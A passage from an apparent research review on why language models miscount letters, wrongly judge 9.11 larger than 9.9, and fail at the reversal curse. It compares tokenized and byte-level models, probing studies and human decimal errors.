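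Another problem with the probes is that they may be able to guess a letter's count from traces of the word's length, since words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier work, noting that a ten-letter token is far more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one. Datta and colleagues left out the usual control test, arguing that no word appeared in both the training and test data. That prevents a probe from memorising words, but not from using length. Acharya and colleagues found that their own counting probes did no better than predictions from simple features such as length until they chose words for which those features didn't help.

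There is good evidence that models have some letter information and fail to use all of it, since probes for first and last letters pass stricter controls. It is much less certain that models routinely reach the right count and then discard it. The finding also may not apply to much larger models, or to models that write out intermediate steps. Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between two and nine billion parameters, but Acharya and colleagues' results suggest that larger models get more spelling information to where it is needed.

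### The same weakness with different wrong answers

The models that Datta and colleagues tested were about equally bad at counting, but they made different errors. The base versions of Gemma and Qwen answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word. Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Datta and colleagues suggest that the tendency to answer "1" comes from ordinary text, where a letter usually occurs once in a word.

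The difference matters to anyone who compares models' answers to detect mistakes. Suppose the correct answers are 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and each model follows its habit perfectly and independently of the others. The last column uses the chance-corrected score from the earlier ten-question example, where 0 is the chance level.

| Pair of models | Both wrong | Same answer when both wrong | Chance-corrected score |
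|---|---|---|---|
| Both always answer 1 | 67% | 100% | 1 |
| One always answers 1, one guesses from 1 to 3 | 44% | 50% | 0 |
| Both guess from 1 to 3 | 44% | 50% | 0 |
| Both guess between 1 and 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.33 |

Every model in the table is right a third of the time. A Gemma model would be nearly useless for checking a Qwen model, because their errors would almost always be identical. A Llama model would disagree with either of them on many of the questions they get wrong, but it wouldn't reliably give the right answer.

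After instruction tuning, most of the models shifted to answering mainly "1" or "2", much like the last row. Llama models would then agree on wrong answers more often than before, without being much better at counting. "Strawberry" has three r's, so a model that answers only "1" or "2" will always miscount them. The tendency toward these answers may have contributed to the familiar wrong answer of two, although Datta and colleagues didn't test the largest models that gave it.

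The models in CharBench also rarely failed on the same letter-counting questions. Uzan and Pinter measured the overlap between two models' errors by dividing the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap was negligible for counting but substantial for most pairs when the task was to find a letter's last position. Much of this difference could be because the models were more accurate at counting. Two models with the average error rates would overlap by about 13% on counting and 51% on last positions even if they failed independently. The measure also ignores whether the two models gave the same wrong number.

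### Giving the network the spelling

To find out how much the hidden letters contribute, researchers can give a network the spelling of its tokens and leave everything else unchanged. Rabe and colleagues made this matched comparison. For each token, they built an extra vector from its first 16 bytes (for English words, its letters), with each byte marked by its position, and averaged this with the ordinary token vector:

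new vector = ½ (token vector + spelling vector)

The tokenizer, the length of the input and the training text stayed the same, and both models processed the text in the same order. The largest pair had about 0.9 billion parameters each. Rabe and colleagues tested them on three spelling tasks:

| Task | Ordinary vectors | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
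| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled, which is good evidence that missing spelling information causes some of the errors in models of this size. But a network also has to learn how to use the letters it receives. The model with the added spelling still got almost three quarters of the counts wrong, and both models usually wrote a word forwards when asked to reverse it.

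Larger models might gain less from added spelling information, because they train on far more text and have more chances to learn spelling from it. When Itzhak and Levy added spelling information in an earlier study, it made almost no difference to how well a model learned to predict text. Rabe and colleagues did see a small improvement in prediction, equivalent to saving about 8% of the computing power, and it persisted when they trained a smaller model on ten times as much text. They did not report whether the gain in letter counting also persisted.

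Tokenization explains why a model has to learn spelling indirectly, and it probably makes letters inside long tokens harder to locate. It doesn't explain why Qwen defaults to "1" while Llama spreads its guesses, since both models receive tokens instead of letters. It also can't be the only reason for miscounting if a model that has the spelling of every token still usually gets the count wrong. Part of the problem is how models learn to combine what they know about spelling into an answer. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word first can help, and this changes the steps the model takes but not its tokenizer.

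Feeding single letters to a model trained on ordinary tokens doesn't cleanly test the remaining question. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that such models use attention in their early layers to recombine the letters into words, and then work with the words. A fairer test needs models trained on individual bytes from the start.

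## Do the errors disappear when the tokenizer is changed or removed?

If a tokenizer causes an error, a model that reads raw bytes shouldn't make it, provided that it matches the token-based model in size, data and training. In English text each letter is one byte, so a byte-level model receives "strawberry" as ten inputs, three of which are r's. If it still miscounts the r's, the cause can't be that tokens hide the letters. In comparisons with token-based models, byte-level models usually handle letters better but still make many of the same kinds of error.

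### How byte-level models cope with longer text

A byte has only 256 possible values, so a byte-level model doesn't need a learned vocabulary, but its inputs are much longer. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 4.56 bytes per token for Llama 3's tokenizer on English web text, so a model that reads bytes must process more than four times as many positions. When they trained two transformers of one to two billion parameters on the same text, the one that read plain bytes needed almost six times as much computation as the one that read tokens.

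ByT5, an early byte-level model, processed the longer byte sequence without shortening it. Most later designs group the bytes into patches and run the largest part of the network on those. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these designs by how they choose patch boundaries. MEGABYTE uses patches of a fixed length. The Byte Latent Transformer chooses boundaries by how hard the next byte is to predict, and H-Net learns them together with the rest of the network. AU-Net, from Videau and colleagues at Meta, ends a patch at each word boundary.

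AU-Net starts with a few attention layers that work on single bytes. The network takes the vector at the end of each word, which can summarise the whole word, and passes it to a much larger stack of layers that receives one vector per word. It then copies the output for that word to every byte position of the next word, applying a different linear transformation at each position, and combines the results with the byte vectors saved from the early layers. After "sat", for example, the word-level layers help to predict "on", and the byte-level layers handle the individual letters. During training, a version with 1.3 billion parameters processed 225,000 bytes per second on each GPU, compared with 210,000 for the token-based model and 47,000 for the plain byte model.

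However, this saving makes AU-Net a less clean test of tokenization. Its largest version has three layers at the byte level and 32 at the word level, so most of the network receives one vector per word, much as it would with a tokenizer. But AU-Net computes that vector from the letters instead of looking it up in a table.

### Spelling improves more than other letter tasks

Videau and colleagues compared an AU-Net of 7.9 billion parameters with a token-based transformer of 7.5 billion, trained on the same amount of text from the same collection. They used CUTE, a benchmark of simple operations on letters and words. These are the results for letters:

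| Task | Token-based model | AU-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Join spelled-out letters into a word | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Say whether a word contains a letter (chance: 50%) | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Delete a letter | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| Insert a letter | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Substitute a letter | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Swap two letters | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge similarity of spelling (chance: 50%) | 40.6% | 48.1% |
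| Average | 39.3% | 42.7% |

Almost two thirds of AU-Net's advantage comes from the first two rows, where the token-based model was already good. On the other six tasks, AU-Net averages 25.4% and the token-based model averages 23.8%. Both models nearly always failed to swap two letters, although both could usually spell the word.

AU-Net did worse at saying whether a word contains a letter, which should be easy for a model that receives every letter. But it also did worse, by a similar margin (61.3% against 69.9%), at the version that uses whole words, so its problem may be with this type of question rather than with letters. CUTE has no counting task, so these results don't directly test the strawberry error.

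Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) made a more closely matched comparison, which included counting, in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. They trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same ten billion bytes of text in the same order, with almost the same amount of computation. One model splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000. The other reads patches of four bytes and has a small extra network that predicts the individual bytes. Both models are built around a 26-layer transformer of the same shape.

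Maliyawala and Lisal tested the byte model and the token model on twelve kinds of letter task, such as counting, reversing and finding the nth letter. With five worked examples in the prompt, the byte model got 20.8% right and the token model 17.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After training on 200 examples of each task, the byte model rose to 53.7% and the token model to 40.0%. Ordinary text probably gives a model little practice in counting or reversing letters, so access to the letters helps mainly once the model has practised. Rabe and colleagues' experiment with added spelling information also supports this explanation.

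The experiment has only one run of each model, and the byte vectors in one started at a different scale from the token vectors in the other. The vocabulary of 8,000 also produces tokens that average about 3.4 bytes, which is shorter than in commercial models. Spelling may therefore have been easier for the token model than it would be for a model with a normal vocabulary.

This pair also gives some evidence about whether byte-level and token-based models make different mistakes. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a short passage, both models scored 28.46%, and they agreed on 86.6% of the questions. Unrelated models with that accuracy would choose the same ending about 25% of the time, and would both be right or both be wrong about 59% of the time, so the agreement is far above chance by either measure. Two models trained on the same text can apparently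 share most of their errors on such a test even if only one uses a tokenizer. The scoring method probably contributed, because it added up the log-probabilities of all the text in an ending, which favours short endings in any model.

### Converting a large model to bytes

Both pairs are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues tested a larger model by converting one that already existed, Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 (the 256 bytes and some special symbols), kept all the other weights and continued the training. The converted model has no patches, so all 64 of its layers process every byte. These are some of the results when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first:

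| Task | Original | Converted to bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a letter (English) | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter (English) | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Say whether a word contains a letter (English) | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Count characters (Chinese) | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Find a character's position (Chinese) | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| Name the character at a position (Chinese) | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Reverse a text (Chinese) | 6.0% | 25.5% |

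Unlike AU-Net, the converted model improved at identifying whether a word contains a given letter. AU-Net's patches may make single letters harder to use, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

On the four Chinese counting and position tasks, the original scored between 6% and 23% and the byte model between about 25% and 37%. Characters hidden inside tokens can explain only part of these errors. Almost two thirds of the tokens that the original uses for Chinese text are single characters, so it already received many characters separately and still usually miscounted. The byte model doesn't receive whole characters either, since a Chinese character normally takes three bytes, which the model has to combine. When the models could reason in writing before answering, the original scored 59–96% on these tasks and the byte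 model 93–100%, so most of the original's errors disappeared without any change to its tokenizer.

The improvement after conversion may not be entirely due to the switch to bytes, because the converted model had extra training that the original did not. That training included conversations about 12,126 Chinese characters and a dictionary of more than 141,000 words. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a matched comparison, in which the original is trained on the same material as tokens.

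### Replacing one vocabulary with another

Researchers can also keep the tokenizer and change only its vocabulary. Two collections of models let them study this on a large scale. Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite with fourteen tokenizers, and for TokEval (2026) Clara Meister trained the 24-layer network mentioned earlier with 85 tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of TokEval found that scores on tests of grammar, school mathematics and programming varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated training runs. Much of the apparent effect of vocabulary on these tests could therefore be noise.

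None of these tests measures spelling, so they don't show that the vocabulary is harmless for it. We also wouldn't expect a different vocabulary to fix miscounting, because most vocabularies contain many tokens of several letters. The models were also weak. Schaeffer and Koyejo gave 49 models from the two collections multiple-choice questions, and none did better than chance when they had to answer with the letter of an option.

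Task accuracy is a fairer basis for comparing such models than bits per byte, because even untrained models get different bits-per-byte scores when their vocabularies differ. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. It accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in benchmark scores among TokEval's trained models, on every benchmark that Schaeffer and Koyejo checked.

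### Faults that bytes remove by design

Some errors do depend directly on having a vocabulary of tokens, and a byte-level model can't make them in the same form.

One example is the under-trained or "glitch" token. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the network, often from a different collection of text. If a username appears thousands of times in a forum archive, it can get its own token. If the developers then leave that archive out of the training text, the network never learns what to do with the token, and the token's vector stays close to its random starting values. A user who types the name can get a bizarre answer. If another company reuses the tokenizer, as Meta did with GPT-2's, its model may have the same fault. A byte-level model reads the name as a sequence of bytes it has seen many times in training, though it may still know nothing about the person.

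Models also predict badly when a prompt ends partway through a token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of "Hello wor", which the OLMo2-1B tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". The obvious continuation is "ld", but the model gives it a probability of only about 0.05%. In training, " world" was always a single token, so " wor" was never followed by "ld". If the prompt is just "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 3%, about sixty times higher, although the prompt contains less information.

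English speakers can mostly avoid ending a prompt partway through a token by stopping after a complete word, without a trailing space. That doesn't work in Chinese, where one token can span several words, or in programming tools that complete a half-typed name. A model that reads plain bytes avoids the problem, because the bytes of "wor" are the same whether or not "ld" follows. Models that group bytes into patches need care to keep this advantage. For example, AU-Net's rule for choosing patch boundaries has to guarantee that adding text at the end never changes an earlier patch.

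Hayase and colleagues also show that a token-based model can avoid the fault without retraining. Their method finds all the valid token sequences that begin with the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the prompt's end. For "Hello wor", these include "Hello" followed by " world". The method then chooses among the sequences using the model's probabilities for them. It adds an average of 0.72 tokens of computation to prompts that need about 23.5. Since the weights stay the same, the information needed for the right continuation must already have been in the model. The same method can make a token-based model write one byte at a time, but the network still works with tokens internally, so there is no reason to expect it to count letters better.

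Most vocabularies have several ways to write the same word, such as one token for "February" with a space in front and another without it. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, tested whether this causes errors. They put brackets around 5% of the less common words in news articles and told open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only those words. In over 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the original word again with different tokens. They swapped the version with a space for the one without, or split the word differently, for example writing "HIV" as "H" and "IV". Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models treat the change of tokens as a successful replacement.

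At least some of these cases have a simpler explanation. A word that follows an opening bracket usually has no space before it, so it gets the token without a space. If a model ignores the instruction to replace the word and copies it without the brackets, it will use the token with a space, so the token changes only because the model ignored the instruction. Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the alternative tokens and found that models often produced a real replacement. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since blocking the ways to write a word pushes any model towards a different word.

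Switching to bytes fixes only part of this problem. A word has only one spelling in bytes, so a byte-level model can't swap one encoding of the word for another, but it could still copy a word that it was supposed to replace.

### What byte-level models lose

The clearest drawback of working in bytes is lower speed. Zhang and colleagues' converted model takes about as many steps per second as the original, but each step produces one byte instead of a token. On the same GPU, it wrote 24 English characters per second, compared with 115 for the original. Given 65,536 bytes of Chinese text to read, it took about 30 seconds to start its answer, compared with 4.5 for the original. AU-Net shows that grouping bytes into patches avoids much of this slowdown during training, but it also gives most of the network less direct access to individual letters.

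Small byte-level models also remember fewer facts. In Maliyawala and Lisal's pair, the byte model answered 7.0% of 200 factual questions and its token-based twin 16.5%. They suggest that a model can store a name more efficiently when it arrives as a few whole pieces. AU-Net had a similar weakness on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but the gap closed with scale:

| Size of the models and training text | Token-based model | AU-Net |
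|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| About 1 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 37.2% | 32.5% |
| About 8 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 51.1% | 50.9% |

The amount of training text is measured in Llama 3 tokens, and AU-Net was trained on the equivalent number of bytes. If the trend holds, reading bytes weakens recall mainly in small models. AU-Net's dependence on spaces is a separate problem. Chinese text has no spaces to mark the words, and on Chinese exam questions AU-Net scored 28.0%, compared with 33.0% for the token-based model.

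Models that write single bytes also make errors that token-based models rarely make. A multiplication sign takes more than one byte, and if the model gets a later byte wrong, it writes a different symbol or no valid character. Zhang and colleagues block invalid sequences as the model writes, but they can't block a wrong character that is valid. Their model also gets stuck in loops. In 46% of its answers, some sequence of eight units occurred more than once, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions.

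The converted model kept most of the original's ability in mathematics and programming but got worse at other skills. It could still copy sentences in all 22 languages tested, but it wrote acceptable text of its own in only 11. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which was entirely in Chinese and English, so the loss may not be inherent to using bytes.

The largest drop was in the pronunciation of Chinese characters. When asked which of four characters sounds the same as another, the original model was right 96.5% of the time and the byte model 57.5%. With written reasoning, the byte model reached 88% and the original 99%. Zhang and colleagues think the byte model has to relearn what it knew about each character because the character now arrives as three bytes. Of the byte model's 85 wrong answers, 71 were option A. If a second byte model also favored option A, the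 two would often give the same wrong answer, even though neither has a learned vocabulary.

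## Why do models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9?

People also blame tokenizers for mistakes with numbers. The best known is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 (or 9.8). As a decimal, 9.9 is larger because it equals 9.90, but among software versions and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. In a small test by 16x Eval that used version numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake by comparing them as decimals and choosing 9.9.

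With only two numbers to choose from, models that get the question wrong always agree, even if they err for different reasons.

### Three explanations

Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes or fewer, starting from the left, and separates them from other characters (*IGC*, 2025). It therefore splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The network receives the same token for "11" here as in "11 apples", and eleven is more than nine. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) classifies the error as a tokenization artifact.

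Models could also learn the wrong order from their training data. Versions, verses, chapters and dates are common in text, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 in all of them. A model trained on many of these may answer a question about decimals as if it were about versions.

Or perhaps models store a number's digits instead of its size. To compare two numbers, such a model has to line up their digits correctly. Whole numbers line up from the right, so 11 is larger than 9 because it has a tens digit. But digits after a decimal point line up from the left, so the first comparison between .9 and .11 is 9 against 1, and .9 is larger. Storing digits makes the error possible, but it doesn't explain why a model would line them up the wrong way.

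| Explanation | Which models should err? | On which numbers? | Should wording matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | those that group digits | any pair like 9.11 and 9.9 | little |
| Training data | any with enough such text | those that look like versions, verses or dates | a lot |
| Stored digits | any that store digits | whole numbers as well as decimals | no clear prediction |

### The error occurs with single digits too

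Qwen2.5-7B receives every digit as a separate token, but it can still make the same mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints the model's reasoning about 9.11 and 9.8. The model found the whole-number parts equal, compared 11 with 8, and concluded that 9.11 was larger. This is only one example, but it shows that the error doesn't require a token for "11". The network apparently combined the two 1s into 11, much as models that receive single letters combine them into words.

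Mistral and Gemma also take digits one at a time, according to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024). In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Gustavo Sandoval reports that the base version of Gemma-2B erred 80% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 5%, while both versions of Mistral-7B erred 20–25% of the time. If these figures are right, post-training almost removed Gemma's error without changing its tokenizer. But they are a rough indication at best, because Sandoval also reports running each model ten times, and ten runs cannot produce a rate of 5% or 25%.

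A better argument against a purely token-based account is Sandoval's main result that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer on 9.8 and 9.11 depends on the prompt format. The error appeared in every run when the prompt had the labels "Q:" and "A:", but never when a plain question ended with "Answer:". The token "11" therefore can't be enough to cause the error. Tokenization may still make it easier for the model to read the digits as eleven, with the wording determining whether it does.

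The 1,000 runs per prompt make this result look stronger than it is. Sandoval set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked its most likely token and in effect repeated one answer. The paper also describes the prompts inconsistently. It gives the error rate of the official chat format as 100% in one place and 95% in another, and an appendix shows the question with "Q:" and "A:" as the version that works. The answer did change with the prompt, whichever format works.

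Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Plain prompt | Prompt with "Q:" and "A:" |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong |

A model that read the digits after the point as whole numbers would get all five comparisons wrong, but Llama got three right, even with the prompt that produces the famous error. The training-data explanation doesn't easily account for this either, because verse 8:12 follows 8:7 just as 9:11 follows 9:8. Both comparisons that Llama got wrong include a number with 11 after the point, but two cases are too few to tell whether that matters.

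### Suppressing the Bible verses

The most direct evidence for the training-data explanation comes from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting models. *Monitor*, which it published in October 2024, describes a search for neurons that were active when a Llama model compared such numbers. Some of these neurons were linked to Bible verses, and suppressing them raised the model's accuracy on comparisons by 21 percentage points.

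This suggests that the neurons push the model towards wrong answers, perhaps by carrying the ordering rule for verses, in which 11 comes after 8, or just by adding irrelevant activity that interferes with the comparison. A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter, describes a case that fits the second possibility. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. After the reader used Transluce's tool to suppress neurons related to Indian cities and currency (Rs is an abbreviation for rupees), the model correctly answered two. Rupees have no ordering rule that could affect a letter count. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that removing a stray association can help even if the association didn't carry a wrong rule.

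Sandoval tried to fix the error by changing attention instead. Each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that run in parallel. When he copied the output of all the heads in layer 10 from a run with the working prompt into a run with the failing one, the model gave the right answer. Copying in the other direction caused the error. These results fit the idea that the prompt affects how the model processes the numbers well before it produces an answer.

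He also claims that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, that seven always fail, and that odd-numbered heads never work. This would be very surprising, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and the architecture treats even and odd ones the same. The paper is also inconsistent, since every even head makes a perfect repair on its own in one figure, but no single head can in a table.

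The repair has little support beyond the original pair of numbers. The error appeared in two of the five pairs, and the repair worked for one of them. Sandoval writes, however, that it worked whenever the error appeared, and calls this 80% of the pairs. Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the tokenizer handles two-digit numbers differently. This explanation is doubtful, because Llama 3.1 has a single token for "10", just as it does for "9".

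### Do models store digits or magnitudes?

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. The model erred on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds, so the size of the difference hardly mattered. If the model compared magnitudes, 121 and 171 should be easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

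They then trained probes to read numbers from the network's internal vectors. Their probes place each digit t on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. Using one circle per digit, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that tried to read the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one for each digit, so very different tokenizers led to similar internal representations.

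To check whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The digits therefore influence the output, but the network probably also represents the number in other ways.

Other researchers have found that models represent the magnitudes of numbers internally. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number. In Mistral-7B, the typical error was about 2.3% of the number's value on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. A separate probe predicted which of two numbers was larger with 93.5–98.9% accuracy across seven models of seven to eight billion parameters. The same models' own answers were right only 50–70% of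 the time.

This gap comes from pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, not from questions like 9.11 and 9.9. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models answered correctly every time. Two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number in the mixed pairs, whatever the values.

An approximate magnitude might not help a model compare 9.11 and 9.9. Yuchi and colleagues found that comparing the magnitudes read by their probes was no better than guessing when the larger number exceeded the smaller by less than about 15%. 9.9 exceeds 9.11 by about 9%. If decimals behave like the numbers in that study, a model would need to use the digits or compare the two numbers directly to answer correctly.

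Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two whole numbers, usually of two digits. Midway through the network, the size of each number determines how far its vector extends in a particular direction. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, and the network adds the two:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

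Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert size into distance. Some neurons in the feed-forward network compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine their results into one answer. When the researchers changed the position of x, the model's choice changed as they predicted.

So this model builds magnitudes even though it receives single digits, and building them may be part of the problem. If Qwen turns the digits after a decimal point into eleven and eight, as it would with whole numbers, comparing those magnitudes accurately gives the wrong answer. This would match the reasoning Qwen wrote out about 9.11 and 9.8, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't test decimals.

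Models also probably don't always use just one representation. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were, and the answers reflected both numerical distance and the number of characters that differ. Telling the models to treat the digits as numbers or as strings reduced this mixture but didn't eliminate it. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models that turn text into vectors for search, the similarity of two numbers followed their written form more closely than their value.

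Comparisons with units show how a model might combine several cues. For example, 110 cm has a larger numeral than 1.2 m but a smaller unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that models did worst when the two quantities were close and these cues conflicted. For close pairs of lengths, simple cues such as which numeral and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. The exact difference in length explained 2%, but these pairs were selected for having almost the same length, so it could hardly have explained much.

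If models compare decimals in this way too, some cues favour 9.11 (eleven is more than nine, and 9.11 has more digits), while the first digit after the point favours 9.9. If these cues are nearly balanced, a small change in the prompt could change the answer, which would explain why Llama's answer depends on the format. This explanation is speculative, but it accounts for more of the evidence than either the tokenizer or the Bible verses alone.

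### Digit grouping has a clearer effect on addition

Tokenization has a much better documented effect on sums. GPT-3's tokenizer treated numbers like any other text, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead cut numbers into groups of three from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested both models on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokenizer splits these as follows:

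- 830 | 208 | 0
- 352 | 945 | 6
- 118 | 315 | 36

The first groups of the two numbers, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and the 1 carried from the next groups makes 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, so the last digit of 1183 has to go into the next token. With commas, the numbers become 8,302,080 and 3,529,456, and the groups in the inputs line up with those in the answer.

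Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well, so the benefit didn't come from familiar punctuation. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help. Without separators, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either input. When its answer had the right length but was wrong, the first three digits were always right and the fourth, where the next token begins in the example above, was always wrong.

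*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of grouping digits into tokens by training small models from scratch. Models that received one digit at a time learned addition and multiplication better than those with tokens of up to two or three digits, and did better on longer numbers. One reason may be that there are only 100 pairs of single digits to learn, but a million pairs of three-digit groups.

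Those training runs didn't include decimal comparison, so they don't show that single-digit tokens would fix it. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on many kinds of number tasks, and after 800 training steps it matched or beat GPT-4o at choosing the larger number. They attribute its earlier weakness to a lack of variety in its training data. The experiment shows that the tokenizer doesn't prevent the model from learning to compare numbers. It doesn't show whether the tokenizer contributed to the earlier weakness, because training can overcome a difficulty whatever its cause. Changing the tokenizer after the model had been trained made the model worse.

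Developers still group digits differently. Hugging Face notes that Llama 1 and 2 and DeepSeek-V2 use single digits, while Llama 3 switched to groups of three. OpenAI may not have changed its tokenizer recently. Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave the same token count, 44,794, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that they share a tokenizer. If they do, any difference between them on decimals must have another cause.

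### Children make the same mistake

Children often think that 1.45 is larger than 1.5 because 45 is larger than 5. In preliminary tests for *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children* (Roell, Viarouge et al., 2017), children below seventh grade did no better than chance when the smaller decimal had more digits. The 24 seventh graders tested next got 88.8% of such pairs right, compared with 97.7% of pairs with the same number of digits, and took longer on the harder pairs.

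After a hard pair, the children were about 80 milliseconds slower on an easy pair, in which the number with more digits was larger. Roell and colleagues conclude that the children still had the rule "more digits means larger" and had to suppress it. *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* reports that adolescents and adults are also slower when the smaller decimal has more digits.

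Children also make this mistake, and they don't have tokenizers, so it can come from applying knowledge of whole numbers to decimals. Models may do the same, since they also see many whole numbers, or they may copy the mistake from text written by people. Models do tend to choose the same wrong answers as students in general. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, when Qwen models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the students' most popular wrong answer 52–59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong options.

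The resemblance to human errors is limited, because part of the human difficulty seems to come from how long a number looks on the page, which can't affect a model that receives only tokens. Pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11 can't show whether a model picks the number with more digits or reads the digits after the point as a whole number, because both lead to 9.11. A better test would be 9.8 and 9.05. A model that picks the number with more digits would choose 9.05, while one that reads the digits after the point as a whole number would correctly choose 9.8, because eight is more than five.

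## Why can a model that has learned "A is B" fail to answer "B is A"?

The reversal curse is a model's failure to answer "B is A" after training only on "A is B". For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The tokenizer contributes to errors with letters and numbers, but it matters much less for the reversal curse, which occurs even when every name is a single token.

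### The experiments of 2023

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with facts that no model could have seen before. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short statements about them. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, all in the same order. The training data also had 30 facts in both orders, to help the models learn that such statements can be turned round. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions with this accuracy:

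| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that gives the wrong name has still learned something about the right one. They compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, and found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In eleven of the runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. Enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents didn't help, and a Llama model failed in the same way.

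When Berglund and colleagues put a statement in the prompt in one order, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models reversed it correctly 97–100% of the time. The failure therefore lies in recalling facts from the model's weights, not in the logic of reversing a sentence.

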